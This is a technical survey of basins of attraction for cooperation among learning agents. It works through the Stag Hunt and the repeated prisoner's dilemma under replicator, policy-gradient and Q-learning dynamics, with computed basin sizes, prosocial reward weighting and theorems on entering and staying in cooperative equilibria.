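# Basins of attraction of cooperation among learning agents: what is proved about reaching cooperation and keeping it

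## The question, the games and the learning rules

When two agents that learn from reward share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the other does, and the pair can settle into more than one lasting pattern of behaviour. In many games, one of these patterns is mutual cooperation, which gives both agents a high reward, and another is mutual defection, which gives both a lower one. The same two agents, with the same learning rule (the formula by which an agent changes its behaviour after each experience), can end in cooperation from one starting point and in defection from another. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a learning rule ends at that outcome.

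"Cooperation" is a technical term here, and the mathematics is the same whether the cooperative outcome is good or bad. Some of the recent interest comes from pricing software. If competing shops let learning algorithms set their prices, the cooperative outcome for the shops is a high price, which their customers pay. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that economists tend to see such cooperation as a harm, while researchers in reinforcement learning usually want more of it.

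We would like to prove both entry and retention for cooperative basins. Entry means that agents starting outside a neighbourhood known to lead to cooperation arrive in it. Retention means that agents that have arrived stay there, even though they keep learning from noisy experience. Theorems about retention are much easier to find than theorems about entry. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that the standard convergence results assume the agents are already in the right region, and leave open which equilibrium they reach from an arbitrary start.

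### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is about the simplest game in which both outcomes can last. The story comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone keeps to his post, and each of them may be tempted to run after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the two-player version the payoffs that all the Stag Hunt calculations below use:

| Your choice | The other hunts Stag | The other hunts Hare |
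|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

A hunter who expects the other to choose Stag with probability q earns 4q on average from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag earns more on average only if q is above 3/4. A hunter who treats both choices as equally likely expects 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so game theorists call Hare the risk-dominant choice. They call Stag payoff-dominant because both hunters earn most when both choose it.

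A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both hunting Stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting Hare. These equilibria are strict, meaning that an agent that deviates alone loses. Its payoff drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. In the game's only other equilibrium, each hunter picks Stag with probability 3/4. Stag and Hare then both earn 3 on average, so a hunter who changes strategy alone neither gains nor loses. This equilibrium is therefore not strict, and learners treat it very differently from the other two.

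### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. The payoffs are usually written R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, T (temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game requires T > R > P > S, and most authors add 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Skyrms uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If the players meet once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2.

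Repetition changes this because a player can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. To compare streams of rewards, theorists use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ for every round it is delayed, so a constant reward of r per round is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. γ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round.

Skyrms works out the case of γ = 0.6 with only two strategies, Always Defect and Trigger. Always Defect defects in every round. Trigger starts by cooperating and switches to defection once the other player has defected. Two Trigger players get 3/0.4 = 7.5 each, and two Always Defect players get 2/0.4 = 5 each. When the two strategies meet, Always Defect gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a total of 7. Trigger gets 1 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4.

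These payoffs have the structure of a Stag Hunt. Trigger is the best reply to Trigger (7.5 against 7), and Always Defect is the best reply to Always Defect (5 against 4). Both equilibria are strict when these are the only two strategies. Adding a strategy that always cooperates makes the Trigger equilibrium non-strict, because that strategy also earns 7.5 against Trigger. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the players must still trust each other to cooperate, as in any Stag Hunt.

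Much of the work on learning agents restricts them to strategies that depend only on the previous round. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) describes such a strategy by five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, there are sixteen ways to respond to the previous round. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked whether each of the sixteen is the best reply to itself. The table lists the four that matter most (C for cooperate, D for defect).

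| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only you defected | Both defected | Best reply to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim Trigger (one-period) | C | D | D | D | if γ > (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | if γ > (T − R)/(R − P) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | not in general |

The two conditions on γ come from comparing the immediate gain from a single defection with the later loss. The defector gains T − R at once. Against win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, it then suffers one round of mutual defection before both players cooperate again, so the loss is γ(R − P). Against Grim Trigger, mutual defection continues forever. With Skyrms's payoffs, Grim Trigger needs γ above 1/2, while win-stay, lose-shift would need γ above 1 and is therefore never an equilibrium. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and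 S = 0, R − P is larger, and the thresholds fall to 1/3 for Grim Trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift.

After a round of mutual defection, two agents who follow this one-period form of Grim Trigger keep defecting, whereas two agents who follow win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the next round.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, does poorly because Usui and Ueda require more than a Nash equilibrium. The strategy must be the best reply after every possible last round, including rounds that two cooperators would never reach on their own. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round with Skyrms's payoffs. A patient player would do better to forgive the defection and return to 3 per round.

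### Three learning rules

A learning rule specifies how agents move from one strategy to another, which a list of equilibria does not. The rule turns the game into a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a law that determines the next state from the present one. Here the state is the agents' current behaviour, or the stored numbers that produce it.

**Replicator dynamics** describe a large population in which strategies that earn more than average grow in share. If x_i is the share of strategy i, f_i its average payoff and f̄ the average payoff in the whole population, the rule is

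dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

The state of the Stag Hunt is a single number x, the share of Stag hunters. Stag earns 4x and Hare earns 3, so the rule becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). Stag therefore spreads at x = 0.8 and shrinks at x = 0.7. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the mixture, so the share of cooperators follows dx/dt = −x(1 − x) and falls from every mixed start. A survey, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), shows the same result for two separate populations in a diagram where every arrow points towards mutual defection.

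**Policy gradient** is a rule for individual agents. An agent's policy is its set of action probabilities, and the agent shifts these in the direction that raises its own expected reward. With θ_i for the adjustable parameter of agent i, V_i for its expected reward and α for the size of a step, the rule is

θ_i ← θ_i + α ∂V_i/∂θ_i.

Suppose the parameters in the Stag Hunt are the probabilities of choosing Stag, p for the first agent and q for the second. The first agent's expected reward is 4pq + 3(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is 4q − 3. Each step therefore changes p by α(4q − 3) and q by α(4p − 3), except that a probability stops at 0 or 1 if the step would take it past that limit. The state (p, q) is a point in a square. Real learners rarely know these derivatives and have to estimate them from rounds they have played, which adds random noise to each step. *On the convergence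 of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) treats exact and estimated gradients in one framework.

**Q-learning** takes a different route to the same end. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each situation s. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and finding itself in situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

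Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε it explores by picking the other one.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, s is the outcome of the last round. Each agent stores eight estimates, one for each of the two actions after each of the four outcomes, and the state of the system is both agents' tables together with the last outcome. Suppose both agents defect round after round, with γ = 0.6, α = 0.1 and Skyrms's payoffs, and one of them currently values defection after mutual defection at 6. The next correction lowers the estimate to 6 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.6 × 6 − 6) = 5.96, and further corrections bring it down towards 5, the true value of defecting for ever. The agent's behaviour stays the same unless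 this estimate falls below its estimate for cooperation, at which point its preferred action switches to cooperation. A Q-learner can thus change its strategy abruptly after a long period of unchanged behaviour, unlike a policy-gradient learner.

### Each learner is part of the other's environment

For a single agent, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the environment has finitely many situations and actions and follows fixed rules, and the step sizes are suitable. The environment does not follow fixed rules when there are two learners, because any improvement in one agent's policy changes the experience that the other learns from (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*).

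Policy gradient in the Stag Hunt shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the first agent starts with a 0.9 probability of playing Stag, the second starts at 0.5, and the step size is α = 0.1.

| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 0.584 | 0.532 |

The second agent at first learns to hunt Stag, because its partner hunts Stag with probability 0.9. If the first agent had stayed at 0.9, the second would have reached 1. But the first agent is also learning, and it moves towards Hare because its partner hunts Stag only half the time. By the third step, the first agent's probability of hunting Stag is low enough that the second agent starts moving towards Hare too, and both end up hunting Hare. At every step, each agent moves in the direction that improves its own reward given what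 the other is doing.

Usui and Ueda avoid the difficulty by having the players take turns, each learning the best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. This makes the equilibria computable. In practice, however, most learners adapt at the same time, and knowing where learning could come to rest is not enough to predict where simultaneous learners will go.

### Existing, being stable and being reached

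Three claims about cooperation are easily confused. The weakest is that a cooperative equilibrium exists. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can be checked by comparing payoffs, as with the thresholds for γ above, without specifying a learning rule. Cooperation is never the only equilibrium, because Always Defect is an equilibrium at every value of γ.

An equilibrium is stable under a learning rule if learning brings the agents back after a small push away from it. The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is unstable under the replicator dynamics. A population at x = 0.75 stays there, but one at 0.76 moves to all Stag and one at 0.74 moves to all Hare. When each player's role has its own population, the stable equilibria of the replicator dynamics are exactly the strict ones. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) restates and extends this classical result.

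Whether agents reach a stable equilibrium also depends on where they start. In some games the starting point hardly matters. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls a state "globally asymptotically stable" if its basin includes every start with all strategies present, and mutual defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is such a state. The Stag Hunt has no such state, because all Stag and all Hare are both stable and each has its own basin. Skyrms concludes that a population of hare hunters can't get to hunting stag under the replicator dynamics, because close to all Hare, hunting hare earns the most and the dynamics lead back there.

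A proof that learning converges does not guarantee that the agents will reach cooperation. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013, originally from 2000) studies policy gradient with very small steps in games with two players and two actions. If the agents' strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt they do converge, and the starting point determines whether both agents end up hunting Stag or both end up hunting Hare, except when it is balanced exactly between the two basins. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient from a grid of 441 starting points in a Stag Hunt. The agents reached mutual cooperation from 27 per cent of them, although the cooperative equilibrium existed and was stable in all 441 cases. The share would change with other payoffs.

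## What a basin of attraction is and how its size is measured

The 27 per cent that Shcherbinin and colleagues found is an estimate of a basin's size. In small games we can calculate the size exactly, and it depends on more than the payoffs.

### Attractors, basins and separatrices

Suppose a learning rule has no randomness. Each starting state x then leads to a single path, and φ_t(x) denotes the state on that path at time t. A state is a fixed point if a path that starts there never leaves. In the Stag Hunt population, the fixed points are Stag shares of 0, 3/4 and 1.

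A fixed point x\* is an attractor if paths that start close enough to x\* stay close to it, and all paths from some neighbourhood of x\* converge to it. All Stag and all Hare are attractors, while the mixture at 3/4 is not. An attractor can also be a larger set, such as a cycle, but every attractor in the examples below is a single point.

In this notation, the basin of attraction of x\* is

B(x\*) = {x : φ_t(x) → x\* as t → ∞}.

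Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use this definition in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, but call the basin a "region of attraction". Two basins never overlap, because a path cannot converge to two different points. A convergence theorem usually guarantees convergence from only part of a basin.

A separatrix is the boundary between two basins. In the Stag Hunt population, it is the point 3/4. With two agents, it is a curve in the square of states (p, q) that passes through the mixed equilibrium at (3/4, 3/4). Agents that start on this curve converge to the mixed equilibrium. The curve has no area, so a starting state drawn uniformly at random from the square has probability zero of being on it.

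Basins need not fill the rest of the space, because some learning rules cycle for ever in some games. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* that in almost all potential games, policy gradient and replicator dynamics instead converge to a Nash equilibrium from every start that gives each action some probability. In a potential game, such as the Stag Hunt, a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own action. The theorem assumes very small steps and exact payoffs. It applies to games with a fixed list of actions, so it does not cover agents that adjust their responses to the previous round of a repeated game.

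The size of a basin is the probability that a start drawn from a chosen distribution lies in it. The distribution is usually uniform, so that all starts are equally likely, but Panageas and Piliouras stress that both the learning rule and the distribution are free parameters of any such measure.

### One Stag Hunt, several basin sizes

For a single population under the replicator dynamics, the separatrix at 3/4 gives the Stag basin a size of 25% with uniform starts.

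Under best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population switches at every moment to whichever action currently earns most. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) restates the known result that in symmetric games with two actions, this rule and the replicator dynamics always move a single population in the same direction. They differ only in speed, so their basins are identical.

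Two separate agents can start with different probabilities of hunting Stag, and now the rule matters. Under policy gradient with very small steps, p changes at rate 4q − 3 and q at rate 4p − 3. Their sum therefore changes at rate

d(p + q)/dt = 4(p + q − 3/2),

while the gap between p and q shrinks. If the sum starts above 3/2, it keeps growing until both agents always hunt Stag, and if it starts below 3/2, both end up hunting Hare. The separatrix is the line p + q = 3/2. It cuts off a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 at the Stag corner of the square, so the Stag basin has size 1/8, or 12.5%. The two agents who started at 0.9 and 0.5 in the earlier example had a sum of 1.4. They were in the Hare basin from the beginning, even though one of them spent its first two steps moving towards Stag.

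Replicator dynamics for two agents multiply each rate by an extra factor:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 3) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4p − 3).

The separatrix is now curved. To find it, Panageas and Piliouras look for a quantity that stays constant along each path. With Skyrms's payoffs, let h(p) = p³(1 − p). The logarithms of h(p) and h(q) both change at rate −(4p − 3)(4q − 3), so the ratio h(p)/h(q) stays constant.

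This ratio predicts the outcome without any simulation. The function h is largest at 3/4. Suppose p starts above 3/4 and q starts below it, so that p falls and q rises. If the ratio is below 1, p cannot reach 3/4 first, because h(p) would then be at its maximum and the ratio would be at least 1. So q gets there first, both agents are above 3/4, and they go on to Stag. If the ratio is above 1, p gets there first and they go to Hare. The separatrix is the set of starts where the ratio is exactly 1:

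p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q).

The separatrix is the solution of this equation that runs from the corner (0, 1) through (3/4, 3/4) to the opposite corner, (1, 0). The diagonal p = q also solves the equation, but it is not the separatrix because agents on it move away from the mixed equilibrium. Integration gives an area of 3(4 − π)/16 on the Stag side, or about 16.1% of the square.

Some starts, such as p = 0.95 and q = 0.45, lead to Stag under one rule and to Hare under the other. Under policy gradient, the first agent moves towards Hare at rate 1.2 while the second moves towards Stag at rate 0.8, and both end up hunting Hare. Under the replicator dynamics, the first agent moves towards Hare at a rate of only 0.057, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 1, while the second moves towards Stag at rate 0.198. The second agent has time to catch up, so both end up hunting Stag.

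The same calculation works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.6 if each agent chooses between Trigger and Always Defect before the first round. Trigger earns 0.5 more than Always Defect against Trigger and 1 less against Always Defect, so it is the better reply if the other agent plays Trigger with probability above 2/3. Panageas and Piliouras calculated the replicator basin for a Stag Hunt with this same threshold, and their figure of 26.4% applies here too.

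| Learning rule | Size of the Stag basin | Size of the Trigger basin |
|---|---|---|
| One population, replicator or best response | 25% | 33.3% |
| Two agents, replicator | 16.1% | 26.4% |
| Two agents, policy gradient | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Two agents, best response | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The two columns show different games, and the last three rows differ because they use different rules. The first two rows differ because they allow different starting points. Two replicator agents that start with equal probabilities stay equal and behave exactly like a single population, with a threshold at 3/4. The single population gets 25% because it can start only on the diagonal of the square, where a larger share of starting points leads to Stag than in the square as a whole.

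Sakos and colleagues prove that in symmetric potential games with two agents, two actions and two competing strict equilibria, policy gradient reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium from more starts than the replicator dynamics if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant, and from fewer if it is not. Stag is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant, so the replicator dynamics reach it from more starts in this table. Sakos and colleagues also simulated random games with up to twenty actions, and policy gradient did better at every size. But the payoff-dominant equilibrium in those games was also the least risky, so the simulations test only the first case of the theorem.

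Hare has the larger basin in every row of the table. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, call the equilibrium with the largest basin "basin dominant" and compare this criterion with risk dominance. In Skyrms's game, Hare is both basin dominant and risk dominant.

We can't infer the size of a basin from the stability of its equilibrium, as Golman and Page point out. If we raise the payoff for Hare from 3 to 3.9, hunting Stag together is still a strict equilibrium and an attractor. But the threshold rises to 0.975, the single-population basin shrinks to 2.5%, and the policy-gradient basin for two agents shrinks to about 0.1%. A theorem that agents return to cooperation after a small push still holds in this game, but it applies to almost no uniformly drawn pair of starting strategies.

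### Rules that almost never agree

In the Stag Hunt, different rules at least agree about most starts. Golman and Page show that a third action can destroy even this. For any small number ε, they construct a symmetric game with three actions in which best-response and replicator dynamics lead a single population to the same equilibrium from less than a fraction ε of the starts. The payoffs depend on a number N, which makes the disagreement more extreme as it grows:

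| Your action | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Action 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a strict equilibrium where everyone plays action 1 and another where everyone plays action 2. If N = 5 and a third of the population starts on each action, the payoff is −1.4 for action 1, about −39.7 for action 2, and 0 for action 3.

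Under best-response dynamics, agents switch to action 3, and the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink in proportion. Action 2 did badly only because some agents were playing action 1. Once action 1's share falls below 1.6%, action 2 earns more than 0 and becomes the best reply, and the whole population moves to it.

Under the replicator dynamics, an action's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average, which is about −13.7 at the start. Action 1 earns well above that, so its share grows along with action 3's, while action 2 almost disappears. Once action 2 is nearly gone, action 1 earns more than action 3, and the population ends up at action 1.

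The same thing happens from every start in which actions 1 and 2 each have a share above 1/N. These starts make up (1 − 2/N)² of the total, which is 36% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100.

Golman and Page admit that such games are unlikely to arise in the real world, so they also give a Stag Hunt with four actions. Hare always pays 2. Stag pays N + 1 against another Stag hunter and 1 against anyone else. A predator earns N² when it meets a prey, which loses N², and both earn 0 otherwise. When N = 10 and the four actions have equal shares, predators earn 25 on average, Stag hunters 3.5 and Hare hunters 2.

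Best-response dynamics first move the population towards predation. When prey become so rare that the payoff from predation falls to that of Hare, only 2% of the population hunts Stag. Hunting Stag then has a payoff of 1.2, so the population moves to Hare. Under the replicator dynamics, the predators' gains and the prey's losses cancel out in the average payoff, which is 1.375. Stag hunters have a higher payoff than this from the start, so they take over. As N grows, almost all starting points lead to Hare under best response and to Stag under the replicator dynamics.

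*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* similarly reports that cultural learning tends to settle on cooperation more often than learning from individual beliefs does, across a class of generalized Stag Hunts. Imitation is not the better rule in general, however, because best response leads to the equilibrium with the higher payoff in the three-action game above.

Golman and Page show that disagreement this extreme can occur only if certain equilibrium actions are almost never the best reply at the start, so that the population first moves towards something else. These are the equilibrium actions that outperform every nearby mixture, within a neighbourhood that does not shrink as the payoffs become more extreme. In the journal version, Golman and Page claimed the result for all strict equilibria, but they corrected this in an erratum.

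### Agents that value each other's reward

A designer who cannot change the game may still be able to change what the agents try to maximise. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study agents that put a weight w on the other agent's reward and 1 − w on their own. Their theorem covers games with two actions, A and B, and these payoffs:

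- Both agents get a if both choose A, and d if both choose B.
- If their choices differ, the agent that chose A gets c and the other gets b.
- The payoffs satisfy a > b ≥ d > c.

In Skyrms's game, A is Stag, a = 4, b = d = 3 and c = 0.

In the theorem, each agent chooses A if it believes the other will choose A with probability at least p\*, and it raises this estimate when it sees the other choose A. If both beliefs start above p\*, both agents choose A, their beliefs rise, and they keep choosing A. If both start below, they keep choosing B. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. For selfish agents in Skyrms's game, p\* is 3/4, so if starting beliefs are uniformly distributed, both start above p\* in 6.25% of cases and both start below in 56.25%. The two-agent rules in the table above give different results in the remaining 37.5%.

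The theorem states that the basin of A grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. The proof is a calculation of the threshold:

p\* = [(d − c) − w(b − c)] / (a + d − b − c).

With Skyrms's payoffs, the threshold is 3(1 − w)/4. An agent that weights both rewards equally (w = 1/2) therefore has a threshold of 3/8 instead of 3/4. It values the outcome at 1.5 when one agent hunts Stag and the other hunts Hare, whichever role it has. Stag is then worth 4q + 1.5(1 − q) and Hare is worth 1.5q + 3(1 − q), and these are equal at q = 3/8.

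Making the agents prosocial greatly enlarges the Stag basin. In a single population, it grows from 25% to 62.5%. For two agents on policy gradient, the separatrix moves from p + q = 3/2 to p + q = 3/4, and the basin grows from 12.5% to 71.9%. If only one of the two is prosocial, the separatrix is p + q = 9/8 and the basin is 38.3%. So a designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's own reward can still do better on average by making it prosocial.

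Peysakhovich and Lerer also claim that A becomes the only attractor if even one agent's weight exceeds a threshold smaller than 1. This threshold is (d − c)/(b − c), which is below 1 only if b is greater than d. In Skyrms's game b equals d, so the threshold is exactly 1, the weight of an agent that cares only about the other's reward. For this agent, Stag is weakly dominant because it is better if the partner hunts Stag and makes no difference if the partner hunts Hare, since the partner then gets 3 either way.

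Weak dominance is enough for the agents in the theorem, because they choose A whenever they are indifferent, but it is not enough for policy gradient. When a selfless agent is paired with a selfish one and p + q starts below 3/4, the selfish agent's probability of hunting Stag falls to zero before its partner's reaches 3/4. After that, the selfless agent's choice has no effect on the selfish agent's reward, so the selfless agent's gradient is zero and it stops learning. About 28% of the starting points in the square lead to this outcome.

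Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained policy-gradient agents on a matrix Stag Hunt in which a lone hunter loses g points. They varied g and the prosociality of one or both agents, and ran 100 pairs for each setting. Making one agent prosocial raised the rate of cooperation, and so did lowering g. They saw the same pattern, with effects of different strength, in three grid games played by neural-network agents.

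In Harvest, one of the grid games, plants are worth more to both players if the players let them ripen. Ripening time does not change the payoff of either equilibrium, but it affected how often the agents learned to wait. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that it changes the proportion of policies that amount to waiting. In games of this size, the basin also depends on how many of an agent's representable policies produce each kind of behaviour.

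### Estimating a basin from repeated runs

For agents with neural networks, nobody can write down the separatrix. Researchers instead draw starting points, run the learning rule from each, and count how many runs end in cooperation. That fraction estimates the size of the basin, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs. If the true size is 12.5%, 441 independent random starts give an estimate that is usually within about 3 percentage points.

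Simulations cannot prove that agents always reach cooperation, because however many runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be slightly above zero. Suppose 100 independent runs all end in cooperation. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level these runs exclude only failure rates above about 3%. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

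The bound also holds only for the distribution the starting points were drawn from. Many learners begin with roughly equal probabilities for all actions. In Skyrms's game, if both agents start with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of hunting Stag, every run of policy gradient ends at Hare. After 100 such runs, a researcher could correctly conclude that Stag is rare from these starting points, but would be wrong to say that its basin takes up less than 3% of the square. If each agent instead starts very close to 0 or very close to 1 with equal probability, a quarter of the runs end at Stag, because both agents need to start near 1.

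When two probabilities describe a starting point, a grid of starting points can replace random draws. Shcherbinin and colleagues used a grid and drew the separatrix from the results. On a 21 × 21 grid for Skyrms's game, with the edges of the square included, 55 of the 441 points (12.5%) lie on the Stag side of the policy-gradient separatrix. Another 11 lie exactly on the separatrix, where rounding errors would decide the outcome.

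Grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Two agents with one round of memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have five probabilities each, and a grid with 21 values for each of the ten probabilities would require about 17 trillion runs. Random draws still work because their margin of error does not depend on the number of dimensions. But they estimate only the basin's size, and give little idea of its shape or of how far a particular starting point is from the separatrix.

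### Basins when learning is random

So far, each starting point has led to a single outcome. When learners work from noisy estimates, two runs from the same starting point can end differently, especially near a separatrix. Each starting point then has a probability of ending at each equilibrium, so the basin is no longer a set of starting points.

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, make this precise. For a learning process that is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, they define the "stochastic basin of attraction" of an equilibrium π\* as

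BoA(π\*) = lim P_t(π\*) as t → ∞,

where P_t(π\*) is the probability that the agents are playing π\* at time t. This number averages over the distribution of starts. A conditional version fixes the start, and for a rule without randomness it is either 0 or 1, which brings back the ordinary basin. The definition needs the guarantee of convergence. If random mistakes can always throw the agents out of an equilibrium again, a long-run probability may exist without telling us anything about where they started.

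For example, suppose two agents play the Stag Hunt with pure strategies. In each round, an agent that is not playing the best reply to its partner's last choice switches to it with probability 1/2. If they start at (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare), they stay there. If one hunts Stag and the other hunts Hare, neither is playing a best reply, so each may switch. They remain mismatched if both switch or neither does, but sooner or later only one will. If the Hare hunter switches, they end at Stag, and if the Stag hunter switches, they end at Hare. These outcomes are equally likely, so the conditional basin of Stag from a mismatched start is 1/2. If all four starts are equally likely, the overall size of Stag's basin is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

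The exact payoffs don't affect this result, because the agents react only to which choice is better, not to how much better it is. Payoffs do matter if the agents learn gradually. Suppose each agent keeps one estimate for Stag and one for Hare, picks the action with the higher estimate, and moves both estimates in small steps towards their true values against the partner's current choice. In a mismatched pair, the Stag hunter learns that Stag is worth 3 less than Hare, while the Hare hunter learns that Stag is worth only 1 more. The Stag hunter therefore tends to switch first. If all four estimates start uniformly distributed over the same interval, the Stag basin shrinks from 50% to about 35%, although the game and its equilibria are unchanged.

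Martucci and colleagues prove bounds on this effect for Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Earlier work on convergence had left the size and shape of the basins as an open problem. Each learner's state records only whether both players cooperated in the last round. Smaller steps make one-period Grim Trigger more likely for some payoffs and discount factors, and Always Defect more likely for others.

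## Staying near a cooperative equilibrium once there

Suppose two policy-gradient agents in Skyrms's Stag Hunt both hunt Stag with probability 0.9. Against such a partner, Stag earns 3.6 on average and Hare earns 3, so both agents move closer to always hunting Stag. Once both always hunt Stag, an agent that switches to Hare while its partner keeps hunting Stag loses 1. Average payoffs change gradually with the partner's behaviour, so switching still loses when the partner is slightly unreliable, but by less. This is why nearby learners return to a strict equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium, both actions earn the same, so any change in the partner's behaviour makes one better than the other.

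### The drift condition

Both agents move at once, so a proof of retention has to follow the pair. Let x be the current state, x\* the equilibrium and v(x) the direction in which the learning rule moves the agents. The drift condition is

⟨v(x), x − x\*⟩ < 0.

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the results. If the inner product is negative, the update points back towards the equilibrium, and a small enough step reduces the distance to it.

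In the Stag Hunt, let a = 1 − p and b = 1 − q be the two agents' distances from always hunting Stag. The update direction is (1 − 4b, 1 − 4a) and the displacement from equilibrium is (−a, −b), so the inner product is

8ab − (a + b).

For two agents at 0.9 this is 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12, and they move closer.

Whether the condition holds at a single point doesn't determine where the agents end up. In the earlier example, it holds at the starting point of the agents who began at 0.9 and 0.5, but they ended up hunting Hare. Their distance from mutual Stag fell from 0.510 to 0.483 in the first step, then rose to 0.503 in the second. To guarantee convergence, the condition must hold throughout a ball around the equilibrium. Agents inside such a ball can't leave it if their steps are small and exact, because leaving would require their distance from the equilibrium to grow.

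As the ball grows, the condition first fails where the two agents are equally far from Stag. When a = b, the condition requires a < 1/4, so the ball has a radius of √2/4, or about 0.354. The part of the ball inside the square is a quarter disc that covers 9.8% of the square, while the true basin covers 12.5%. No larger ball would fit inside the basin, because this one already touches the separatrix at the mixed equilibrium. The ball misses lopsided starting points such as (0.98, 0.55). This point leads to Stag because its coordinates add up to more than 3/2, but it is 0.45 from the corner and so lies outside the ball.

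A certified region is a neighbourhood on which someone has proved convergence, and as this example shows, it can be smaller than the basin. The region's size depends on how much a player loses by deviating alone. In this game its radius is that loss multiplied by √2/4. If the payoff for Hare is 3.9 instead of 3, the loss is 0.1 and the region covers only about 0.1% of the square.

### Policy gradient with noisy estimates

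REINFORCE, a common way to estimate gradients from play, multiplies the reward an agent received by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of what it did. For an agent at 0.9 whose partner is also at 0.9, this gives:

| What happened | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted Stag | 0.81 | 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 |
| The agent hunted Stag, its partner Hare | 0.09 | 0 |
| The agent hunted Hare | 0.10 | −3/0.1 = −30 |

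The average is 0.6, which is the correct gradient. But with a step size of 0.01, one round of hunting Hare lowers the agent's probability of Stag from 0.9 to 0.6, which puts the pair on the separatrix. With a step size of 0.001, the same round lowers it only to 0.87.

Giannou and colleagues prove a retention theorem that allows for this noise. It covers games with finitely many agents, situations and actions, in which every round has some chance of being the last. The agents update their policies only between episodes. Their policies depend only on the current situation, which in a repeated game can be the outcome of the previous round. Every situation must have a positive probability of occurring whatever the policies are. The theorem applies to Nash equilibria for which the drift condition holds on some neighbourhood, including every strict equilibrium.

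The step size in episode n is

α_n = c/(n + m)^s, with 1/2 < s ≤ 1.

The upper limit on s makes the steps add up to infinity, so the agents never stall on the way. The lower limit makes the squares of the steps have a finite sum, which bounds the total effect of the noise. Any systematic error in the estimates must also shrink fast enough, and their variance must not grow too fast. REINFORCE alone may violate the variance requirement, because its estimates become enormous when some action has a probability near zero. Giannou and colleagues let the agents explore at a rate that falls over time, which requires s to be above 2/3.

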